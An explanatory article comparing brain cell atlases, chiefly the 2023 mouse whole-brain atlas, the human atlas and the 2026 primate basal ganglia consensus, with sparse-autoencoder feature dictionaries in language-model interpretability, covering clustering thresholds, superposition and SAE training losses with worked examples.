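# Brain cell atlases and sparse-autoencoder feature dictionaries: how far the comparison holds

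## Cell types, learned features and the idea of a census

A brain cell atlas sorts the cells of a brain into types and records where each type lies. Neuroscientists make one by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells and grouping similar cells. A feature dictionary is a list of patterns that recur in the internal activity of an artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, make one by training a simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on this activity. People can often identify what an entry corresponds to, such as a landmark or a mistake in computer code.

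Brain cell atlases and feature dictionaries are both lists produced by an algorithm rather than from a prior theory of what should be there, and both describe a system whose parts nobody specified one by one. Since 2020, interpretability researchers have also borrowed the language of cell biology. The resemblance could still mislead, because an atlas lists kinds of cells, which anyone with a microscope can count, and it is much less clear what a feature dictionary lists.

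### Neurons, genes and types

Brains consist mainly of neurons, which carry electrical signals and pass them to other neurons, and glia, several kinds of cell that insulate, feed and defend the neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. The study of single neurons goes back to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist who in the late 1800s drew them from almost every part of the nervous system in dozens of species. *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, credits Cajal with setting the field's agenda for the next hundred years, which was describing individual neurons in detail, first by their shape and later by their electrical behaviour.

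Nobody can describe the human brain's 86 billion neurons one at a time. If neurons fall into types whose members share a shape, a pattern of connections and a function, then what an experimenter learns from a few neurons of one type applies to the others of that type. The Transmitter essay adds that researchers need types to understand how circuits fit together and to find out which cells go wrong in a brain disease. Both tasks require measurements on large numbers of single cells, and the methods for that arrived only in the past two decades.

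The most influential of these methods measures gene expression. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a brain cell and a liver cell use different sets of genes, as a researcher explains in Biohub's *AI has entered the biology chat*. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, which often serves as the template for a protein. The RNA molecules in a cell make up its transcriptome, and a sequencing machine can turn them into a list of numbers, one for each gene. An algorithm then groups cells with similar lists into clusters.

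A cluster is only a candidate for a cell type. According to the Transmitter essay, many neurobiologists distrusted the first clusters because it was unclear whether they matched the types defined by structure, function and wiring. They match very well in the retina, but it is still unclear whether they do in other regions. A neuron's transcriptome also changes with its recent activity, hormones and injury. These temporary conditions are called cell states, and two cells of the same type can look like different types when they are in different states.

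Much of the money and coordination for this work came from the US National Institutes of Health. In 2017 its BRAIN Initiative, a programme to develop new tools for studying the brain, began the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network, a consortium of laboratories. The Initiative describes the network's goal as generating comprehensive three-dimensional atlases that combine molecular, anatomical and functional data. In December 2023 the consortium published a set of papers that classified cells across the whole mouse brain into more than 5,000 types. Its successor, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, continues the work with more emphasis on the human brain. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, is one of the main producers of data and classifications in both networks.

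### Activations, mixed neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or activation vector. In the layers that interpretability researchers studied first, each number in the list belongs to one artificial neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which define a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A transcriptome is also a point in a space, with one dimension for each gene, so this part of the comparison holds mathematically.

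Artificial networks have a great advantage as objects of study because an experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them and try any input, as *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out. The obvious plan is then to look at which inputs activate each neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a network that classifies images in *Zoom In*, an essay from the AI company OpenAI. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads. They had several independent lines of evidence for the curve detectors. For example, when they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle became active, and when they set the connection weights by hand to detect curves, the handmade version behaved much like the original.

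Other neurons had no single clear meaning. One responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and the researchers could find no subtle property that these shared. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make it harder to trace how a network works, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

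The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a property that the model represents and uses, such as the presence of a car.

An example with two neurons shows how this can work and where it fails. Every activation is a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles but can fit five spaced 72 degrees apart. Each feature's score is how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so the highest score identifies the active feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points in feature 2's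 direction. Feature 2 then scores 0.62, while features 1 and 3 score only 0.19 each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* has a version of this in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together. Anthropic's researchers tested this on a toy network that had to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons. Bricken and colleagues summarise the work on toy models as showing that superposition can arise in ordinary training when the useful features are sparse in the data. Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in a real network, where one neuron detected only cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing is unlikely to have come from an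 inability to tell cars from dogs.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with four equally likely features and a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain possible in three quarters of cases, and the average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, two tokens always remain possible, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

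If the hypothesis is right, we should look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder searches for a set of them such that adding a few together in the right amounts approximately reconstructs any given activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word "feature" in the field: single neurons, directions in activation space, the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. It is safer to call a learned entry a latent and to keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Whether a latent matches a feature must then be checked case by case. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than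 an artefact of one model.

### Where the comparison comes from

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In* and later the head of Anthropic's interpretability team, has done much to spread the biological comparison. The 2020 essay starts from the microscope, which made a new science possible by letting people see cells, and suggests that close inspection of neural networks might do something similar on a smaller scale. It makes three central claims, modelled on three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks; features connect through weights to form circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks, which it calls universality. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The essay cites this error as a reason to state bold claims even at the risk of being wrong.

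The essay uses the comparison mostly to make a point about method. The researchers who wrote it worried that colleagues saw their work as too qualitative to be science, and they answered that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, still describes the field as largely qualitative.) The essay comes near the idea of a catalogue only when it discusses universality. If universality held in the strongest sense, it says, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in across models. If universality mostly failed, researchers would be like biologists in a world where every species had cells with completely different organelles, and might have to settle for studying a few important models. The essay's evidence for universality was, by its own account, anecdotal, and consisted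 of a couple of simple visual features that turned up in several networks.

Olah tried out more analogies a year later in a self-described rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Olah compared interpretability researchers to early anatomists at their first dissections, features to genes under selection or species competing for niches, and a polysemantic neuron to a gene with several unrelated effects. Olah also made an observation directly relevant to classification, that larger vision networks sometimes have several specialised features where smaller ones have a single general feature. Olah could not find the right biological counterpart for this, as a family tree of species, a large ecosystem with more niches and the duplication of a genome each fitted only partly. Olah called most of the note's analogies very speculative.

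Later papers still compare features to cells, but with caveats. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, likens features to cells as the fundamental units of their respective systems, but also calls the notion of a feature elusive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in a model, just as cells are the building blocks of living things. They caution against taking this too literally, since cells are well defined and their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". In a Stanford lecture on the paper, Joshua Batson, a co-author who had earlier worked on genomics and microscopy, explained the word "biology" by saying that training, like evolution, produces complicated objects, and that one can study how they work without a full theory of the process that produced them.

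The borrowing has mostly gone from biology to interpretability. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, notes that insights from this kind of interpretability have yet to shape much research in neuroscience. All of these comparisons pair a feature with a cell, a gene or a species rather than a cell type, although a cell type looks like the closer match. A type includes many cells, just as a latent is active on many tokens. One of Batson's examples responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures and in indirect mentions. Treating a dictionary as a census therefore takes the analogy further than the people who introduced it did.

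### What a census requires

Several words for lists of this kind overlap in ordinary use. A taxonomy divides broad classes into narrower ones and need not include counts. An atlas also gives the location of each type. A parts list is an inventory of components without an account of how they work together. A dictionary, in the mathematical sense used in interpretability, is a set of vectors from which one can rebuild data by adding up a few at a time. A good dictionary rebuilds the data well with few entries, but its entries need not correspond to things in the world.

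A census requires more than any of these: a population, a unit, a set of categories and a claim about how much of the population was counted. In a national census, the population is everyone who lives in the country on a given day, and the unit is a person. The categories include age groups and occupations. The statistical office claims to have reached nearly everyone and estimates how many people it missed.

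A cell atlas fits this pattern fairly well. Its population is the cells of, say, the adult mouse brain. Its unit is the cell, which has a membrane around it however cells are classified. The disputes are about the categories, such as where one type ends and the next begins, how many types there are, and whether another laboratory would draw the same lines.

For a feature dictionary, even the population and the unit being counted are in doubt. The natural population is the set of activations at some layer of a model, but that set depends on the text researchers choose to run through the model. If the unit is one activation, the latents are odd categories, because several are active on the same token, whereas an atlas assigns each cell to one cluster. If the unit is the feature, nobody can identify one before the analysis. Researchers also fix the number of latents in advance, so that number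 cannot simply count as a finding.

Coverage matters most to people who want to use dictionaries for safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped to one day support claims such as that a model will never lie, and suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something "to enumerate over" and so a way to reason about all of a model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. Pursuing it would require some way to tell whether a set of features was complete. Atlas builders can partly test for completeness by comparing their sample with independent estimates of how many cells each brain region holds, although the true number of cell types is unknown. Researchers have no independent count of any kind for a language model's features.

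## How a brain cell atlas is made

The 2023 atlas of the whole mouse brain is a good example to follow from start to finish, because its methods section gives the numerical rule that separates one cell type from another. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. They measured gene expression by sequencing cells taken out of the brain, which gave them a list of types, and by imaging thin slices of intact brain, which showed them where each type lies.

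### From tissue to a table of numbers

The team used 317 mice, nearly all of them seven to ten weeks old. They sliced each brain into sections about a third of a millimetre thick, then worked under a microscope to cut out the regions they wanted, following a standard three-dimensional map of the mouse brain. Some regions were too small to cut out alone, so the team took them together with their neighbours. They treated the tissue with an enzyme for half an hour to loosen it, then passed the pieces through narrower and narrower pipettes until they separated into single cells.

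For most samples, the mice carried a genetic label that makes neurons fluoresce, and a sorting machine then picked out the fluorescent cells. About 1.5 million of the 7.0 million cells did not go through this sorting. Seven million cells are roughly 5% of the number in one mouse brain, but these came from hundreds of animals and include more neurons than a random sample would. The sequencing data can therefore show which types exist, but they do not reliably show how common each type is.

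A machine from 10x Genomics then enclosed each cell in a droplet with its own DNA barcode. Enzymes copied the cell's RNA into DNA and attached the barcode. A sequencer could then read material from thousands of cells at once, and a computer could use the barcodes to work out which cell each molecule came from. The result is a table with one row for each cell and one column for each gene. The team used two versions of the 10x kit, v2 for about 2.5 million cells and v3 for about 4.5 million, and analysed the two sets separately at first.

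Many rows in such a table do not describe a healthy single cell. Taking an adult brain apart damages cells, and damaged cells leak RNA. Sometimes two cells share a droplet and look like one hybrid cell, called a doublet. The team checked how many genes they had detected in each cell, how likely it was to be a doublet, and how strongly it expressed 62 genes that are very active in nearly all healthy cells. For most neurons, they required at least 2,000 detected genes. The filters removed 43% of the v3 cells and 29% of the v2 cells, leaving about 4.3 million. Yao and colleagues describe these filters as stricter than those in wide use, and they expect that some cell types lost more cells than others, especially large, fragile neurons.

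### When two groups of cells stay apart

The team's software picks out the genes that vary most between cells and condenses them into a smaller number of combined measures. It then links each cell to the cells most similar to it, with stronger links between cells that have many neighbours in common. An algorithm divides this network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The software repeats this procedure inside each group until no further split passes a test.

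The test compares two groups gene by gene. In the v3 data, a gene counts as a difference between them if it meets four conditions:

- At least 50% of the cells in one group express it (40% in the v2 data).
- Its average expression differs more than twofold between the groups.
- The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01 after correction for the number of genes tested.
- The share of cells that express it is more than 70% lower in the other group. If the shares are *p* and *q*, then (*p* − *q*)/*p* must be greater than 0.7.

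Each gene that meets all four conditions contributes up to 20 points to a score, and two groups stay separate only if their score exceeds 150. A split therefore needs at least eight such genes, since seven can contribute at most 140 points. A cluster must have at least 4 cells in the v3 data and 10 in the v2 data.

Suppose the software tentatively splits 260 cells into group A, with 60 cells, and group B, with 200. One gene is active in 80% of the cells in A and 20% of those in B. The drop is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the gene counts if it also meets the other conditions. Another gene is active in 80% of A and 30% of B. Its drop is only 0.625, so it does not count, even though it is active in a clearly larger share of A. If ten genes count and each adds 16 points, the score is 160 and the software keeps the split. If only seven genes count, it merges the groups again, even if all seven are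 active in every cell of A and in no cell of B.

The researchers chose the threshold score of 150, and no biological fact requires that value. The number of clusters depends on this threshold and on the data. It is not fixed in advance, but another reasonable threshold would give a different number.

A cluster can also pass the test without being a cell type. In the v3 data alone, the team found 933 clusters that had passed but were noise, mostly doublets or degraded copies of other clusters. To find doublets, they searched for sets of three clusters in which one seemed to combine the distinctive genes of the other two. To avoid mistaking real intermediate types for doublets, they required the other two to be only distantly related and inspected borderline cases by eye.

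Combining the v2 and v3 data gave 5,283 clusters. The team then removed more noise clusters by hand, some because they did not appear in the images of intact brain. That left 5,200 clusters and just over 4.0 million cells.

### Locating the clusters in the brain

Once cells have been taken out of the brain, researchers know only which region they cut each cell from. The team recovered the cells' locations with MERFISH (multiplexed error-robust fluorescence in situ hybridization), which identifies RNA molecules inside a thin slice of tissue. Fluorescent probes attach to the RNA of chosen genes, and a microscope photographs the slice in several rounds. Each gene's RNA lights up in its own pattern of rounds, and the patterns differ enough for software to tell hundreds of genes apart and catch misreadings.

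Researchers have to choose the genes beforehand. Yao and colleagues used their clusters to pick 500 genes that together distinguish as many pairs of clusters as possible. They then imaged one male mouse brain in 59 slices, each 10 micrometres thick and 200 micrometres from the next, and obtained usable data from about 4.3 million cells. Software compared each imaged cell with the average profile of each cluster and assigned it to the closest match.

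This works better for broad groups than for narrow ones. The team tested the 500 genes on sequenced cells whose cluster they already knew, and recovered the right subclass (a broad group of clusters) 97.2% of the time and the right cluster 76.6% of the time. A few hundred pairs of very similar clusters cannot be separated in the images at all. The team also checked its results against images of several other brains, male and female, from Xiaowei Zhuang's laboratory at Harvard, which had chosen a different panel of 1,147 genes. The locations of the subclasses largely matched between the two sets of images. The Harvard group described its own atlas in a companion paper, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023).

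The imaged slices cover 10 micrometres out of every 200 from front to back, or about 5% of the brain. Because the slices are evenly spaced and their cells weren't sorted for neurons, they give a much better estimate of how common each type is than the sequenced cells do.

The images also changed the list. They showed that some clusters of astrocytes, a kind of glia, contained cells from visibly different places. The team split these and a few very mixed hindbrain clusters again, with the required score lowered from 150 to 80. The images also had gaps where imaged cells matched no cluster well. To fill them, the team sequenced cell nuclei, which are easier to extract intact than whole cells, from the midbrain and hindbrain, and added 31 clusters made up mainly of these nuclei. The final count was 5,322, so the number does not come from a single rule applied evenly to the whole brain. (A later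 mouse taxonomy has 6,721 clusters.)

### From clusters to a hierarchy

A flat list of 5,322 clusters is hard to work with, so Yao and colleagues arranged them in a hierarchy. They averaged the gene expression of the cells in each cluster, then grouped clusters with similar averages. For the upper levels they used only 534 genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. They also tried all 8,460 genes that distinguish clusters, but the transcription factor genes gave a hierarchy that better matched what biologists already knew about where cells lie and how they develop.

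The algorithm has a setting that controls how finely it divides. A coarse setting gave 48 groups, which became the first draft of the classes, and a fine setting gave 240, which became the first draft of the subclasses. The researchers then compared the drafts with the brain images and split, merged or moved groups by hand, ending with 34 classes and 338 subclasses. They also added a level of supertypes between subclass and cluster by running the algorithm within each subclass and again adjusting the result by hand.

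| Level | Total | Neurons | Other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Subclass | 338 | 315 | 23 |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 1,156 | 45 |
| Cluster | 5,322 | 5,205 | 117 |

Neurons account for 98% of the clusters, although a brain also contains many other cells. Neuroscientists often classify neurons by the chemical they release, such as serotonin, but the atlas does not always group them this way. Its serotonin class has 32 clusters, but the neurons in 12 of them release glutamate instead, and are included because the rest of their gene expression is so similar. Some entries are also not types in the everyday sense. The four supertypes of oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, correspond to stages a single cell passes through as it matures.

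The atlas depends partly on prior theory. An algorithm proposed the groups, but researchers chose the genes it used partly because they agreed with existing knowledge, and researchers made the final decisions about the borders between groups. The algorithm played a larger role in defining the clusters at the bottom of the hierarchy than the classes at the top.

### What the mouse atlas showed

Cell location provides the closest thing to an independent test of the list, because the software formed the initial clusters from gene expression. Each neuronal subclass lies mainly in one part of the brain, and subclasses with similar gene expression tend to lie near each other. Some inhibitory neurons of the cortex are a partial exception, since the same types occur across many cortical areas. Glia are more widespread, although several groups of astrocytes are limited to particular regions. Yao and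 colleagues take the match between cell type and location as strong support for their classification. They consulted the images when they revised the groups, so the test is not fully independent, but those revisions affected only a small fraction of the clusters.

Cell clusters also differ between the upper (dorsal) and lower (ventral) parts of the brain. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most clusters, many of them small, localised and similar to one another. The cortex and related structures have fewer clusters, which are more distinct and more widespread. For example, the neurons that release glutamate in the cortex and related structures form 517 clusters, while those in the midbrain and hindbrain, counted with the dopamine and serotonin neurons there, form 1,431. Uneven sampling cannot easily explain this difference, since the team sequenced far more cells from the cortex.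 The team suggests that evolution has preserved many specialised cell types in the ventral brain because it handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, while dorsal cell types have expanded and diversified more rapidly.

The difference in the number of types is probably less certain than the difference in how similar the types are. Ventral clusters differ from each other in fewer genes, so a stricter threshold would probably merge more of them than it would cortical clusters.

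Yao and colleagues' third main finding is that 52 sets of transcription factor genes tend to be active together, and that different combinations mark different groups of cells at every level of the hierarchy. One set, best known for its part in blood cell development, marks inhibitory neurons in the midbrain and pons. The team could assign cells to the right subclass with an accuracy of 0.98 using all 8,460 distinguishing genes, 0.94 using only the 534 transcription factors, and 0.75 using 534 genes chosen at random.

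This comparison is somewhat circular, since the same 534 genes were used to define the subclasses. The clusters are better evidence, because the software formed them without giving transcription factors any special role. The average profiles of different clusters are least alike when only transcription factors are compared, so these genes do seem to separate cell types especially well. That makes biological sense, because transcription factors help set a cell's identity as the brain develops.

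The team could also check whether the time of day had produced false types. About 1.1 million of the sequenced cells came from mice in the dark phase of their daily cycle. Body-clock genes changed their activity across much of the brain, yet the dark-phase cells fell into the same subclasses as the others, and the only subclass without them had just 22 cells. Even so, Yao and colleagues warn that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type" and that better methods or evidence from brain development may require changes.

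### The adult human brain

A comparable atlas of the human brain has to rely on tissue from people who have died. Kimberly Siletti, then at the Karolinska Institute, and colleagues sequenced RNA from cell nuclei because whole cells rarely survive freezing. They sorted more than three million nuclei, from about 100 dissections in three donors, into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. The clusters fall into 31 superclusters, and the sample included about two million neurons and one million other cells, according to the institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types*. All three donors were men, Scientific American reports, although the team added one sample of motor cortex from a woman.

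Three million nuclei are roughly one in 50,000 of the cells in a human brain, while the mouse team sequenced the equivalent of one in 20 of a mouse brain's cells. The human atlas could easily miss a rare cell type, and three donors are too few to show how much people differ.

A "cluster" is the narrowest level in the mouse atlas but a middle level in the human one, so the 5,322 mouse clusters correspond more closely to the 3,313 human subclusters than to the 461 human clusters. The mouse count is still higher, but this does not show that mice have more types of brain cell than people do, because the two teams used different tissue and methods, and the mouse team sampled its brains far more densely.

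The human and mouse atlases show a similar general pattern, which is easier to compare than their totals. The human clusters largely follow the cells' developmental origin, and the brain stem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Siletti found this a little surprising and told Axios (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023) that it probably reflects the complexity of the brain stem's circuits. Because a separate study of another species found something similar, the dorsal–ventral contrast is harder to dismiss as an accident of the mouse study.

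### The basal ganglia and a shared set of names

By 2023, the field had two large atlases with different levels and labels. The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network set out to build a single classification of brain cells across several species. It began with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement, learning and habits. The results came out on 12 November 2026. The Allen Institute's *Scientists create landmark cellular atlas* reports that more than 50 institutions and hundreds of scientists took part.

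Published figures for the size of the basal ganglia atlas depend on which data are counted. A report in China Science Daily by 李 (2026), *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关*, gives 25.5 million cells from humans, macaques and marmosets, including 21 million from six human brains. The classification itself is based on 1.8 million nuclei. Other data sets were then used to test the classification or were labelled according to it.

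*Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the main paper, arranges the cells in 4 neighbourhoods, 12 classes, 36 subclasses and 61 groups. The preprint and the network's overview, *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), explain how the researchers arrived at the groups and their names. They first clustered each species' cells separately, using a version of the mouse atlas's method that also corrects for differences between donors. They gave the clusters provisional names from earlier atlases, then mapped each species onto the others to find corresponding types. They also searched the older literature for well-known types that sequencing studies had missed or barely sampled.

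Next, the teams compared the draft with other kinds of evidence. Spatial methods showed where the cells lie. Patch-seq, which records a neuron's electrical behaviour, shape and gene expression together, showed whether the groups also differed in ways that affect how a circuit works. Data from more than 150 additional human donors showed whether the same types appeared in other people. The teams repeatedly adjusted the borders between clusters in light of these results, partly by computer and partly by hand.

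The procedure greatly shortens the list. Medium spiny neurons, the main neurons of the basal ganglia, form 130 clusters in humans, 85 in macaques and 132 in marmosets, yet the consensus has only 61 groups for cells of every kind. Before creating a group from a difference in one species' data, the researchers looked for a counterpart in the other primates and, where they could, for a difference in location, shape or electrical behaviour. This standard is more demanding than the mouse atlas's eight genes, and it makes a group a better candidate for a real type than a cluster from a single data set.

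It also connects the clusters to earlier research. Anatomists have long divided the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, into two interlocking compartments called striosomes and matrix. The mouse atlas had separated the neurons of these compartments but had not labelled them "striosome" and "matrix", so specialists could not look them up by name. The consensus uses the established names, and the Allen Institute records the matching labels from the mouse and human atlases as synonyms.

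Comparing species in this way can also reveal cell types that were missed before. Johansen and colleagues found a type of medium spiny neuron that mixes striosome and matrix features and makes up only about 1% of medium spiny neurons. The older atlases already contained these cells, as one numbered cluster in the human atlas and two supertypes in the mouse atlas (one labelled "0279 STR D2 GABA_6"), but no one had recognised them as a distinct type.

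The procedure also has drawbacks. When researchers use the literature to draw the borders, agreement with the literature doesn't independently confirm them. Looking for types that all three primates share also makes it harder to identify types that only one species has. And some errors can go undetected despite all the checks. For example, two of the 61 groups had no counterpart in the earlier mouse and human atlases, and Johansen and colleagues suspect that these cells came from neighbouring tissue accidentally included in the dissection.

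In The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026), the neurobiologist Peter Strick, who was not involved, compared the atlas to the parts list in a kit, which one takes out first "to make sure that everything's there". A lot of later work will start from this list. Unlike the maker of a kit, the makers of the atlas had to infer the list from the parts they found, so they treat it as open to revision. Other scientists can propose on a public platform that a group be split or merged, and the network can adopt these proposals in later versions. Michael Hawrylycz of the Allen Institute expects the next release to cover the whole human brain, according to 李.

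## How a sparse-autoencoder dictionary is made

Like a cell atlas, a feature dictionary starts from a very large table of numbers, but each row represents an activation instead of a cell. A sparse autoencoder describes each row as a sum of latents, often dozens of them, rather than sorting the rows into groups.

### Collecting the activations

Researchers first choose a site, the place in the model where they record activations. Most current language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer has two parts that read this list and add to it. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) contains the artificial neurons. A dictionary covers only the site that its activations came from.

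Bricken and colleagues chose the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer model. They ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, through the model and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each. That gave them 10 billion activations, of which they used about 8 billion. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected abstract features there and partly because the residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the MLP, so training takes less compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) picked a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 because they wanted one with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

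The activations need little filtering, far less than the mouse atlas needed, because a computer reads every activation exactly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team at Alibaba, 2026) also discarded activations of extreme size, many of which came from the first token of a text.

The choice of text matters, much as the choice of tissue does for an atlas. Only 0.13% of tokens in the Pile are in Arabic script. Training on text with none would not push the autoencoder to learn a latent for the script, even if the model processed Arabic well. The main practical limits are storage and computing. Eight billion activations from one site in a model with nine billion parameters take about 100 terabytes, according to Lieberum and colleagues.

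### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of latent strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the activation, a list of *n* numbers.
- *E* is a table with *m* rows, one for each latent, and *n* columns. The encoder multiplies each row by *x*, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for that latent.
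- *c* is a list of *m* numbers, called biases, that raise or lower the scores.
- ReLU is a function that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the others alone.
- *f* is the resulting list of *m* strengths. Latent *i* is active if its strength *f*ᵢ is above zero.
- *D* is a table with *n* rows and *m* columns. Column *i* is the direction of latent *i* in activation space, scaled to length 1.
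- *b* is a fixed list of *n* numbers that the decoder adds every time.
- *x̂* is the reconstruction.

The columns of *D* are the dictionary. The number of latents *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Bricken and colleagues tried values of *m* from 512 to 131,072 for activations of 512 numbers.

Training adjusts *E*, *c*, *D* and *b* to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average. In the original version, the loss for one activation is

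*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all the latents (the L1 norm) multiplied by *λ*, a number that the researchers choose. A larger *λ* gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

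Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than the activation has numbers could copy its input. It could also rebuild the same activation in infinitely many other ways, and the penalty selects among them. The standard training procedure starts from random directions. At each step, the software takes a batch of several thousand activations and slightly changes every number in the autoencoder to lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues ran a million steps with batches of 8,192 activations.

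The loss includes neither the text that produced the activation nor the word the model went on to predict. Training therefore does not directly push a latent to match a recognisable kind of text or to change the model's output in a sensible way, so if a latent does either, that is evidence in its favour.

### A worked example

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and equals (3, 4). Ignore *b*, and suppose that the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two codes rebuild the activation perfectly:

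| | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second. The second code has the lower loss for any positive *λ*, and this would also be true if the penalty counted active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

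The loss does not depend on which code matches what the model does. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for French text and (0, 1) for questions, and that the model computes the two separately. If French questions are common, the loss still favours a latent for French questions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that sparse autoencoders combine independent features in this way in toy models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

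Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, and gives every possible activation its own latent. This autoencoder would be as sparse as possible and would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would reveal no structure. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. In practice, the limit on dictionary size prevents this case by forcing different activations to share latents.

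### Three ways to enforce sparsity

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes training settle on strengths that are too low. In the example, let *s* be the strength of the latent (0.6, 0.8). The loss is then (5 − *s*)² + *λs*. With *λ* = 1, the correct strength of 5 gives a loss of 5, but a strength of 4.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. Gao and colleagues give this side effect as one reason to drop the L1 penalty.

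Their alternative, TopK, keeps the *k* latents with the highest scores and sets all others to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and researchers choose the number of active latents directly. In the example, if each row of *E* equals the matching direction and the biases are zero, the three scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. ReLU would keep all three and produce (6, 8), twice the correct length. Biases of −4 would switch off the first two latents but also cut the third from 5 to 1. Training can partly compensate by changing the weights, but with ReLU the same bias affects both whether a latent is active and how strong it is.

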